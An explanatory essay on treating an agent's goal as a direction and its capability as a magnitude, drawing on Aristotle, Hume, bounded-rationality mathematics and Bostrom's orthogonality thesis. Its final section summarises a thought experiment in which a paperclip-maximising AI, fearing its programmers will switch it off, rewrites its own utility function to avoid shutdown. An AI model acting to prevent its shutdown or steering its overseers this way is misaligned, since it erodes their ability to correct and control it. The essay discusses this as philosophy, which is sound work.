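# Goals as the direction of intelligence and capability as its magnitude

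## What it means to separate purpose from capability

Philosophers and computer scientists who study agents, meaning things that act in an environment, often separate what an agent aims at from how much it can achieve. For example, suppose a programmer writes a chess program that plays to win. It searches ahead through moves and replies and scores each position it reaches as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, or an estimate in between for an unfinished game. It then picks the move whose worst outcome, over all the opponent's replies, has the highest score. If the programmer copies the program and reverses the sign of every score, the copy plays to lose, but it runs on the same computer and examines just as many positions per second.

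Losing at chess takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose. In problems called selfmates, for example, White must force an unwilling Black to deliver checkmate, and a beginner can't solve most of them. A spectator who judged two equally skilled programs by their wins and losses would still call the one trying to win a master and the one trying to lose hopeless.

Two programs with the same machinery can still succeed at different rates. If forcing a loss is harder than forcing a win, the program that tries to lose will reach its goal less often. Any measure of strength that counts successes therefore depends a little on the goal.

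### The basic terms

A goal is what a system's behaviour or decision process aims at. Economists and computer scientists often write it as a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. A program that plays to win has U(win) = 1, U(draw) = 0 and U(loss) = −1, and one that plays to lose has −U.

As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a classical result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a utility function is unique only up to an affine transformation. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, leaves the preferences unchanged. Scores of 60, 50 and 40 therefore express the same goal as 1, 0 and −1, and scoring a win at a million does not make a program a better player.

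A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In chess, it assigns a probability to every legal move in every position. A system's goal and skill both shape its policy, but the policy specifies only what the system does and how often.

Capability is what a system could achieve if it fully used its knowledge, skills and resources. A grandmaster who deliberately loses a game for a bribe is still just as capable. Capability is limited by both resource and representation constraints, and *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a guide for lay readers, gives an example of each. A resource constraint is a limit on time, energy, memory or computation. McCarthy estimates that a chess program relying on brute force and known rules of thumb must examine 200 million positions per second to beat a world champion. A representation constraint is a limit on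 which differences in the world a system can register and act on. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, provided that its users respected its limits. Its concepts covered bacteria, symptoms and treatments but not patients, death or recovery, so a faster computer would not have helped it register that a patient had died.

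Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuit of a given goal explains a system's behaviour. Writers also use the word to mean simply having a goal, which is a different property. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "this decision optimises that function" predicts it well. In the running example, a mouse is in a grid with a piece of cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores lowest, and one that always makes the uniquely best move scores highest. A mouse that hesitates and doubles back scores in between, though it may still want the cheese.

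Rajcic and Søgaard also show how easy it is to mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of purpose. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse trying to reach the hole behaves no differently from one that wanders.

Some scales mix purpose with capability. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's scale for the "purpose" of AI systems. At level 0, a system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal, but others easily redirect it. At level 2, it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short horizon. The scale therefore tracks first whether a system has a goal and then how firmly it holds that goal. Combining these may suit regulators, who want one threshold, but a low score leaves it unclear which property is missing.

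### Direction and magnitude

An arrow can represent purpose by its direction and capability by its length. Suppose a gardener adds 3 kilos of tomatoes and 4 kilos of beans to the year's harvest. With tomatoes on the horizontal axis and beans on the vertical, the gardener's work is an arrow from (0, 0) to (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its angle with the horizontal is about 53 degrees. Better tools and longer hours might extend the arrow to (6, 8), twice the length at the same angle. An equally skilled gardener who cares more for tomatoes might produce (4, 3), an arrow still of length 5 but at an angle of about 37 degrees.

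Any such arrow has the form (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ is the angle and r the length, and either can change while the other stays fixed. The angle represents which outcomes a system pushes towards, regardless of how well it succeeds. The length represents how far it can move outcomes in that direction. On this view, an agent's goal determines its direction and its limits determine its magnitude. The two chess programs are then arrows of roughly equal length that point in opposite directions.

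An arrow of length zero has no angle, so a system that can't change anything shows no direction, whatever its goal. The arrow's length and angle also depend on the choice of units. Switching to grams to weigh the beans changes both, even though the garden stays the same. A utility function can't supply the unit because its own scale is arbitrary, so measuring magnitude requires a unit from some other source.

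### Aristotle and Hume

The distinction is much older than computers. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to hit "the mark we have set before ourselves". He praises it when the mark is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the mark is bad. He grants that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly and end up with a great evil. Virtue, in his account, makes people aim at the right mark.

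Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, which can serve any end, from practical wisdom, which takes the right means to a good end. He argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because reasoning about action starts from a premise about what is best, and wickedness makes people wrong about that premise. A defender of the separation can answer that cleverness alone is capability, and that Aristotle has included good aims in the meaning of "practical wisdom". Aristotle's own remark that a clever bad man reasons correctly towards a bad end supports that answer.

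David Hume separates reason from motivation more sharply in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argues that reason discovers relations between ideas and connections between causes and effects, and that neither discovery moves someone who doesn't care about the effects. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to pay his debt and go to market. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". He also argues that a passion is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be false or conflict with reason. Even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger would not, he says, be contrary to reason.

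Hume uses "direct" in a different sense from the arrow's direction. He writes that the impulse to act comes from passion and that reason only directs it, meaning that reason finds the route. The arrow's direction represents the outcome the agent aims at, which Hume attributes to passion.

Hume does allow that learning can change what people want in one way. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it isn't. Someone who wants a thing only as a means will stop wanting it once he finds that it doesn't work. Philosophers call these derived aims instrumental goals, and they call the aims an agent has for their own sake final goals. If Hume is right, more knowledge can overturn a great many instrumental goals without changing the final ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws on Hume to support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that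 an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

McCarthy brought the same division into computer science when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money, so a strong robot and a weak one that run the same program may have the same intelligence but achieve very different things. The definition requires a goal but doesn't specify which one, so a program that plays to lose can count as intelligent just as one that plays to win can.

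McCarthy, however, wrote that intelligence comes in kinds as well as degrees. Chess programs, he wrote, reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player uses, by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding. Treating capability as a single magnitude hides the fact that two equally strong chess players may be very unequal at everything else.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from a numerical reward), accepts McCarthy's definition but thinks it leaves open what it takes to have a goal. Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton* cite a 2016 essay in which Sutton, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answers that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it. A resident can usefully think of a thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while the technician who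 repairs it does better to think about its parts. In a 2020 commentary, which mkschleg summarises in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton added this idea to the definition by describing a goal-achieving system as one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

This means that whether the thermostat has a goal depends on who is looking at it, which seems at odds with the importance Sutton gives goals elsewhere. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that without one there is "just a behaving system". Patel proposed that large language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton said this doesn't count as a goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. Sutton's two positions are compatible if describing a pure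 predictor in terms of outcomes doesn't help us understand it. But then he and Patel disagree about which description is more useful, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that.

Others deny that programs have goals at all. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), people define a chess program's search space and choose its search method, and the goal of winning is theirs. That may be so, but the reversed sign still distinguishes the two chess programs and predicts which one will give away its queen. The objection bears on whether machines have purposes of their own, and much less on whether aim and skill can vary independently.

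In a talk abstract, Sutton (2023) also wrote that the world is generally much bigger and more complex than the agent, whose computational resources are "never enough". A textbook chapter that shares McCarthy's title, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, says that acting intelligently requires actions that suit both the agent's goals and its "perceptual and computational limitations". By that standard, a slow program can act intelligently even if it loses to a fast one.

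### Goals as representations

Psychologists have a stricter idea of a goal than the one Sutton's thermostat satisfies. Abel and Ho treat goals as an agent's internal representations, which steer it towards rational behaviour and combine with its other representations, including knowledge of the world. Their example is a runner who wants to complete the Boston marathon and avoid injury. When the runner learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, they add it to their training routine. The new knowledge changes the runner's behaviour without changing the goal.

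Experimenters use this separation to tell goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after little further training, they take that as evidence that it represents a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep to the old route. This is perhaps the best reason to think that purpose and capability are really separate in animals, since the experimenters change one and watch the behaviour adjust around the other.

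Abel and Ho's other examples make the separation seem less clear-cut, because behaviours can't be added the way arrows can. A rat might want a big cheese and a small blue one off to one side on one occasion, and the big cheese and a small pink one off to the other side on another. If it averaged the best routes for the two goals, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that combined the goals before planning would collect all three.

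How an agent represents a goal can also affect how well it pursues that goal. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for roughly the same behavior, but the second is easier to start planning from, because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Some representations cannot express certain goals. In reinforcement learning, designers commonly write the goal as a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the most recent state. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A limit on representation can therefore restrict what an agent can aim at, as well as what it can do.

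### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether behaviour can reveal goal and capability separately. An observer sees only the moves, and a lost game could come from a weak player who wanted to win or a strong one who wanted to lose. A longer record of games helps only if the observer already assumes something about the player's aims or skill.

They also disagree about whether limits only shorten the arrow or also change its direction. Abel and Ho describe a driver whose mental map of a town leaves out the bike paths. The omission changes nothing, because cars can't use them. But a gardener who can't tell bean seedlings from weeds throws the beans on the compost heap. The harvest falls from (3, 4) to (3, 0), and the arrow now points at tomatoes alone, though the gardener still wants beans as much as before.

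The remaining dispute is over whether goals change as capability grows. Hume thought that knowledge corrects only the aims that rest on beliefs. Aristotle thought that a person with bad aims could not achieve the best kind of practical reasoning.

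## The argument that goals set the direction and constraints set the scale

Many researchers use parts of the argument that an agent's goal fixes its direction and its limits fix its magnitude, but none has set it out in full. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) comes closest to the wording. It pictures intelligent systems as points in an abstract space and suggests measuring a system's overall competence as "the magnitude of a point on the manifold". The position of each point depends on the system's senses, possible actions, energy, speed and memory, but not on its goals.

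Work on decisions under limited resources provides what is missing. Put together from that work, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent has several options, and its goal ranks the outcomes to which they lead.
2. The ranking alone does not tell the agent which option is best. Finding out takes resources, and every agent has a limited supply of them.
3. An agent that spends nothing on the search follows a default policy, which is the same whatever its goal.
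4. The price of moving a given distance from the default is also the same whatever the goal.
5. With what it can afford, the agent shifts probability towards the options that its goal ranks higher, in whatever way gains it the most.

Therefore, an agent's goal determines which way its behaviour departs from the default, and the agent's resources determine how far. Either can change without the other.

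Few people would deny that agents rank outcomes or that searching takes resources. One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) calls intelligence "the ability to use optimally limited resources including time to achieve goals", which, like McCarthy's definition, does not specify the goal. Another entry, however, holds that nobody can consider how an intelligent system functions apart from its situation and goal. It is easier to doubt that an agent's default behavior and the effort needed to depart from it are independent of its goal. An agent's habits usually reflect what it wanted in the past, and some goals may take more effort to pursue than others, as forcing a loss at chess may be harder than forcing a win. The theory of bounded choice makes both claims exact, so it is at least clear what follows if they hold.

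### Deriving the argument from bounded choice

Standard decision theory assumes an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, however much effort it takes to find. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that a predator would catch an antelope long before the antelope had compared every escape route. They therefore add a penalty for changing from one set of probabilities to another.

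The argument rests on the assumptions that the cost of making something happen depends only on its prior probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost of bringing about an event of probability p is −(1/β) log p, where β is a constant. Suppose an agent has eight options, all equally likely by default. Settling on one takes three halvings, from eight options to four, two and then one, and each halving has the same cost.

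The idea comes from physics. A piston that squeezes a gas molecule into one half of its box fixes one bit of information, and the work this takes depends on the temperature. Turning a train to face north instead of south also fixes one bit but takes far more energy. The quantity 1/β is the amount of utility exchanged for each unit of information, and β is the inverse temperature.

The agent starts from a default policy p₀ and moves to a policy p. On average, this costs 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent chooses p to maximise

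Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where both sums run over the options x. The first term is expected utility and the second is the cost.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one option to another. At the maximum, no such move helps, so U(x) − (1/β) log[p(x)/p₀(x)] must have the same value for every option. Rearranging gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z,

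where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The goal enters this formula only through U, and the resources only through β. Ortega and Braun's own terms are close to direction and magnitude. They represent "the direction of change" by the utility and call β a "resource parameter".

Suppose an agent has three actions, a uniform default and U = (1, 0, 0), so only the first action has any value. At β = 1, the actions have weights e, 1 and 1, so the first gets e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.58 of the probability.

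| β | Policy if U = (1, 0, 0) | Policy if U = (0, 1, 0) | Divergence from default, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.045, 0.91, 0.045 | 0.73 |

Changing the goal to (0, 1, 0) rearranges the same probabilities so that the second action has the highest. The divergence, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), stays the same. Raising β makes the agent favour its preferred action more strongly but never changes which action that is. At β = 0, the policy is the default and does not depend on the goal, just as an arrow of length zero has no direction.

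The probabilities depend only on the product of β and U, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves them unchanged. A β of 3 therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the scale of U, for example by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The same ambiguity makes it hard to recover β and U from behaviour.

Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative, which produces an "anti-rational" agent that favours the worst outcomes. With β = −3 and U = (1, 0, 0), the agent takes the first action only 2 per cent of the time. But β = 3 with U = (−1, 0, 0) gives the same policy, so one can keep β positive and let the goal alone set the direction.

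In a longer task, each decision point can have its own β. Setting β to infinity where the agent moves and to minus infinity where its opponent moves gives the chess program's rule of judging each move by its worst outcome. If an agent's β varies between decisions, so does its magnitude, and any single figure for its capability is some kind of average.

### What β measures

Treating β as a resource raises a puzzle, because an agent that calculated the best trade-off between utility and cost would be solving a harder problem than the one it was trying to avoid. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits, and that the formula is an observer's description of the result. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) also says that an agent whose planning stops early looks from outside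 as if it were optimising the trade-off.

Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10, with numbers around 5 the most common. The agent draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and remembers the highest number so far. Each extra draw raises the expected maximum, but by less than the one before. If each draw takes 0.02 off the agent's payoff, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws.

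In the three-action example, the number of draws corresponds closely to β. An agent that samples actions at random and keeps the best one it has seen finds the valuable action with probability 1 − (2/3)^m after m draws. This probability is 0.56 after two draws and 0.91 after six, close to the probabilities at β = 1 and β = 3. Beyond that, each further draw has about the same effect as raising β by 0.4.

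The match is worse when the actions have three different values. If U = (1, 0.5, 0), the exponential formula makes the best action more likely than the middle one by the same factor as the middle one is more likely than the worst. But an agent that keeps the better of two random draws picks the best, middle and worst actions 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 of the time. Those factors are 5/3 and 3, so no value of β fits. Ortega and Braun prove that the two policies converge as the number of draws grows, but this is weaker than it sounds, because both end up picking the best action almost every time. With a small budget, search still favours better actions, in proportions that depend on the budget. The claim that resources change only the length of the arrow is therefore exactly true of the exponential policy, but only roughly true of this kind of search.

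The default also affects what the agent does. Suppose habit gives the three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the agent wants the second. At β = 1, it still takes the first action 68 per cent of the time, and the second becomes its most common choice only when β passes about 2.1. So U gives the direction in which behaviour moves away from the default, and someone who saw only the resulting behaviour could easily mistake a habit for a goal.

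A well-chosen default can also answer an old objection to exponential choice rules, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. For example, a commuter may be equally likely to take the train or the bus. If the bus company adds a second, identical bus and the default is uniform over vehicles, the probability of taking the train falls from a half to a third, although the commuter has gained no real alternative. If the default instead splits the original bus's probability between the two buses, the train's probability stays at a half.

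β measures only how well an agent chooses among its options. A crane operator and a child with a toy crane may choose equally well, but the operator can lift a girder. The derivation therefore covers limits on deliberation, and a complete measure of magnitude would also have to count what the options can do.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) later collected the theory in one place. Researchers have since used it in reinforcement learning and in experiments on human behaviour, according to *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019).

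### Physical measures of intelligence

Several recent theories define intelligence in terms of energy and information, and they separate the goal from the resources in much the same way. Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, starts with the physical work an agent causes. Fagan credits the agent with the difference between what happens in its surroundings and what would have happened if it had stayed passive, so a climber who watches an avalanche gets no credit for it.

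Fagan then applies a projection, an operation that keeps only the part of the work that serves a given goal. In the same way, a harvest of 3 kilos of tomatoes and 4 of beans counts as 3 to someone who wants only tomatoes. Dividing by the information that the agent irreversibly processes, as a computer does when it erases memory, gives

goal-directed intelligence = goal-relevant work / information irreversibly processed.

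If a robot causes 12 joules of work, 9 of which serve its goal, and irreversibly processes 3 nats, its goal-directed intelligence is 3 joules per nat. The same 12 joules would have a different projection onto a different goal. In Fagan's account, an agent can also do less work if its representation of the world is too coarse.

The projection is optional, however. Fagan's main measure leaves it out and divides all the work the agent causes by the information, which gives a magnitude without a direction. A robot that knocks down a wall by accident can therefore score as well as one that builds it. Both measures are also ratios, so an agent that does very little work can outscore one that does a great deal but uses information less efficiently. Fagan specifies the projection only as whatever extracts the relevant part, so someone else has to supply the goal.

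Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that Fagan measures an agent's effect on the world and ignores the quality of what the agent knows. Djordjevic writes that the goal, or criterion of success, "is a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone". Users can set it to survival for an animal or to an assigned task for a machine.

Given a criterion, Djordjevic separates how much a system can do from how efficiently it learns. Adaptive reach is the system's average probability of success over a range of environments. Acquisition efficiency is the amount of information the system gains, per unit of energy it dissipates, about the features of the future that matter for the goal. A trained system that no longer learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero but may have a very wide reach.

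In a toy example, each observation consists of two bits. The first determines the right action and the second is irrelevant. Three agents learn from eight observations each, and Djordjevic estimates their reach over 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits.

| Agent | What it stores | Useful information | Energy used (1 = minimum for erasing a bit) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | The relevant bit | 1 bit | 16 | 1.00 |
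| Lookup table | Both bits | 1 bit | 24 | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | The irrelevant bit | 0 bits | 16 | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the lookup table both make no mistakes in training, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. Only the rule learner still performs well when the number of irrelevant bits grows.

Suppose the goal changes so that the second bit determines the right action. By the same definitions, the noise memoriser now has 1 bit of useful information and the rule learner has none, while the lookup table still has 1. The framework accommodates any goal, but what these agents have learned is not equally useful for every goal. An agent with a given β does equally well whichever of three actions it wants, because it relies only on effort. Once an agent has learned things, the magnitude of its capability depends on the goal.

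One response is to measure capability over many goals at once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) presents a measure by Heitzig and Potham that does this "without asking which goal the human holds". It raises the person's capability of reaching each possible goal to an exponent ζ of at least 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is certain to reach any of four possible goals has a power of log₂ 4 = 2, and relabelling the goals makes no difference. If ζ is 2, one certain success adds twice as much to the sum as two even chances together. The measure doesn't depend on any single goal, but someone still has to choose which goals to include.

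### Value as resource minus spread

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, combines goal and resource in one formula. An agent divides a resource of total size E, such as money, energy or computing time, among several channels. Channel i receives eᵢ and has a nonnegative weight wᵢ, which represents how much the channel contributes to the goal. Qian assumes that returns diminish, that the values of separate channels add up, and that changing the resource's unit only adds a constant to value. Together, these assumptions imply that value is Σ wᵢ ln eᵢ.

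The best division follows the weights, so a channel with 30 per cent of the weight gets 30 per cent of the resource. The value is then

K ln E − K H(k),

where K is the sum of the weights, k is the list of weights after dividing each by K, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the weights are equal.

A gardener with 100 hours and K = 1 who cares only about tomatoes gets a value of ln 100 = 4.61. If tomatoes and beans matter equally, the gardener spends 50 hours on each and the value is 4.61 − 0.69 = 3.91. Doubling the hours adds 0.69 in either case, so the resource term behaves as the argument requires. But the spread of the goal also affects the total, since caring equally about two crops lowers it by as much as losing half the hours.

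But it is unclear what the single-minded gardener has more of. Qian accepts that values under different goals have no common scale, and the two gardeners' totals fall under different goals. One can compare how much each gardener gains from a given proportional increase in hours, but that is the same for both.

Qian defines the alignment of two goals as the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The cosine is 0 for the goals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and about 0.22 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Qian interprets a negative cosine as conflict, but the cosine can't be negative because the weights can't be. The formula therefore can't represent the conflict between two chess players who each want the other to lose.

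### What Qian's experiments tested

Qian's experiments concern another part of the theory, which adapts John Kelly's 1956 result about gambling. A gambler who spreads money across the horses in a race, then bets the proceeds on the next race, can grow the money faster with a good tip. The tip raises the growth rate by at most the mutual information between tip and winner, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Qian replaces the winner with the state of the world, the tip with the agent's perception, and the money with any resource the agent can reinvest.

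In the first test, four language models chose one of seven actions for each of 100 items. Qian used 48 items to work out how far to trust each model's answers and the other 52 to calculate how fast a gambler who relied on them would have grown a stake. A model with 7 billion parameters was right 96 per cent of the time, and its answers carried 1.78 nats of information about the correct action and produced 1.42 nats of growth per item. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 79 per cent of the time, with 1.28 nats of information and 0.92 nats of growth. A model from another family had 8 billion parameters but was right only 86 per cent of the time, with 1.51 nats of information and 1.11 nats of growth. The amount of information therefore rose with accuracy rather than size. When Qian made the gambler overconfident in the answers, the stake shrank with three of the four models.

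Qian then fixed a set of predictions in advance and ran ten models from five families on three classification tasks of 240 items each. Over the 30 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between information and accuracy was 0.977. Growth on new items rose by 0.935 nats for each additional nat of information. The slope was 0.953 in a pooled analysis of 42 combinations that added mathematical reasoning, programming and a simulated machine. One of the twelve checks failed because the rank correlation between information and accuracy in programming was only 0.43. The six small models in that task had such similar accuracies that ranking them meant little.

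The pattern is regular but weak evidence for separating goals from capability. On the items used for calibration, growth equals information by arithmetic, as Qian acknowledges, so a slope near 1 on new items mostly shows that each model keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Every model also had the same goal, to give the correct answer, so none of these tests changed the goal while keeping capability fixed.

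A later experiment did involve changing goals. Qian's theory describes a population of agents with somewhat different goals. A controller pulls the goals towards a target, while the environment rewards some departures from it. The average goal should settle at a distance from the target that grows with the spread of goals and the pull of the reward, and shrinks as control gets stronger.

Qian tested this in 72 runs with populations built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The prediction applies only if the agents' goals stay spread out, but the widest spread in any run was 4.85, below the minimum of 5.31 that Qian had set in advance. The agents converged on the same goals, and changes in reward or control made a population jump from one goal to another instead of shifting gradually as the theory predicted. Near the point where it jumped, weakening the reward brought every run to the target,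 while strengthening control had no effect. Qian now treats the law as mathematics with no known application to language models. A companion prediction fit the results better. When agents competed for a shared pool, the differences in their growth matched the differences in their information to within 0.046 nats.

### Whether goals can have an angle

One can object that describing goals with arrows and cosines relies on a misleading metaphor. Intelligence plausibly comes in amounts, but goals do not. Winning at chess, growing beans and curing malaria have no natural order, and people don't ordinarily measure the angles between them or compare their lengths. Someone who thinks of goals as directions will start to assume that any two have a midpoint and that each has an opposite, though neither may exist. Even the word "orthogonality" in Bostrom's thesis means only that various combinations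 of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not refer to right angles.

For the exponential policy, at least, the equations define both an angle and a length once the outcomes have been listed. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) describes the centred log-ratio, a map that statisticians use to study proportions. The map divides each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities and takes the logarithm. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding vectors, and raising them to a power corresponds to scaling a vector.

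With a uniform default, the exponential policy becomes the vector β(U − Ū), where Ū is the average utility. This arrow points along the centred utilities, and its length is proportional to β. For U = (1, 0, 0), the centred utilities are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the arrow has length 0.82 at β = 1 and 2.45 at β = 3. If the default isn't uniform, the arrow has the same direction and length but starts from a different point.

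The formulas for length and distance in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) make this an ordinary Euclidean space, so angles have their usual meaning. The goal (1, 0, 0) is 120 degrees from (0, 1, 0), 30 degrees from (1, 0.5, 0), which gives half credit for the second action, and 180 degrees from its reverse, (−1, 0, 0). Centring removes any constant added to U, and multiplying U by a positive number changes the arrow's length but not its direction. The angle between two goals therefore does not depend on the arbitrary scale of their utility functions.

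The length depends on the measure of distance. *Quasi-symmetry and geometric marginal homogeneity* (2025) notes that the straight lines of this space are also a kind of straight line in information geometry, another mathematical treatment of probabilities. But the two treatments can give different distances. On the log-ratio measure, raising β from 1 to 3 triples the distance from the default, and the distance has no upper limit. On the divergence that Ortega and Braun use, the same change multiplies the distance by six, and with three actions no policy can be more than 1.10 nats from the uniform default.

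The angle between two goals also depends on how the outcomes are listed. If somebody splits the third action into a slow and a fast version, both worth nothing, the angle between the first two goals drops from 120 degrees to 109, even though the agents want just what they wanted before. With a thousand outcomes, it is almost exactly 90. Weighting each outcome by its default probability solves this, because splitting an outcome then splits its weight as well, and the angle remains 120 degrees. But the angle then depends on the default, so people who disagree about what an agent would do by default will also disagree about how far apart the goals are.

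## The orthogonality thesis and how it differs

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates goals from intelligence, so it is easy to mistake for the argument that goals set an agent's direction and limits set its magnitude. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An artificial mind could surpass every human scientist and strategist and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

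The thesis concerns which agents could exist. Bostrom notes that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might find it hard to give it the goal they wanted. He also thinks the goal of counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human-like values.

### Planning for any goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. A planner proposes plans, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one whose outcome ranks highest. Only the ranking depends on the goal, as with the two chess programs. A contractor paid to count the sand on Boracay would survey the beaches and make sure not to count any beach twice. An agent that wanted the count for its own sake could make the same plans.

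This definition doesn't depend on whether the goal is sensible. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild toothache on Monday, even though he minds the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting events and arranging his schedule.

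The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, means greatly outperforming people in virtually every domain, and that these domains should include thinking about which goals to have. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it is hard to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. An agent that wants paperclips can consider a different goal, but its only standard for comparing the two is how many paperclips each would produce, so it will usually keep the goal it started with.

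The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an agent couldn't give up paperclips for a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an agent that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer protects the thesis, but if every change of goal shows that the earlier goal wasn't final, then final goals resist persuasion by definition, and we can't learn anything about real agents from that resistance.

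### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

If Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, an agent won't acquire new final goals just by learning more. This blocks one objection to the thesis, that a highly intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and be motivated by them. But Hume's theory is controversial, and Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the theory is false.

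One possibility is that beliefs do motivate, but stronger desires can override them. Suppose that any agent that learns its factory is poisoning a river acquires some motive to close it. An agent with a strong enough desire for paperclips would still keep the factory open. Bostrom's thesis would then survive, but the direction-and-magnitude argument would have a problem, because knowledge is part of an agent's capability and would slightly change the direction of its behaviour.

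Alternatively, an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It might be very good at engineering and persuasion but lack whatever faculty it would need to fully grasp a moral truth.

Bostrom also suggests that somebody might build a system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Neither Hume's theory nor those of his opponents would then apply to it. This suggestion is less convincing than the other two because Bostrom has to assume that the builder could make such a system pursue any given goal, which is most of what he wants to show.

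### Bostrom's caveats

Bostrom qualifies the thesis in three ways. Complex motives take up memory, so a very unintelligent system may be unable to have them. A goal may also have to be connected to how an agent makes decisions before the agent counts as having it, and this takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. Saving the words "cure malaria" on a chess computer doesn't give it that goal. Finally, if an agent can modify itself, its goal may affect its intelligence. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

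Self-modification can also change an agent's goals. If storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, the agent does better by deleting it. An agent may also adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise as soon as it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later makes the code easier for them to inspect, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Much later it meets thousands of equally powerful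 rivals, and similar concessions leave paperclips with only a small share of its utility function.

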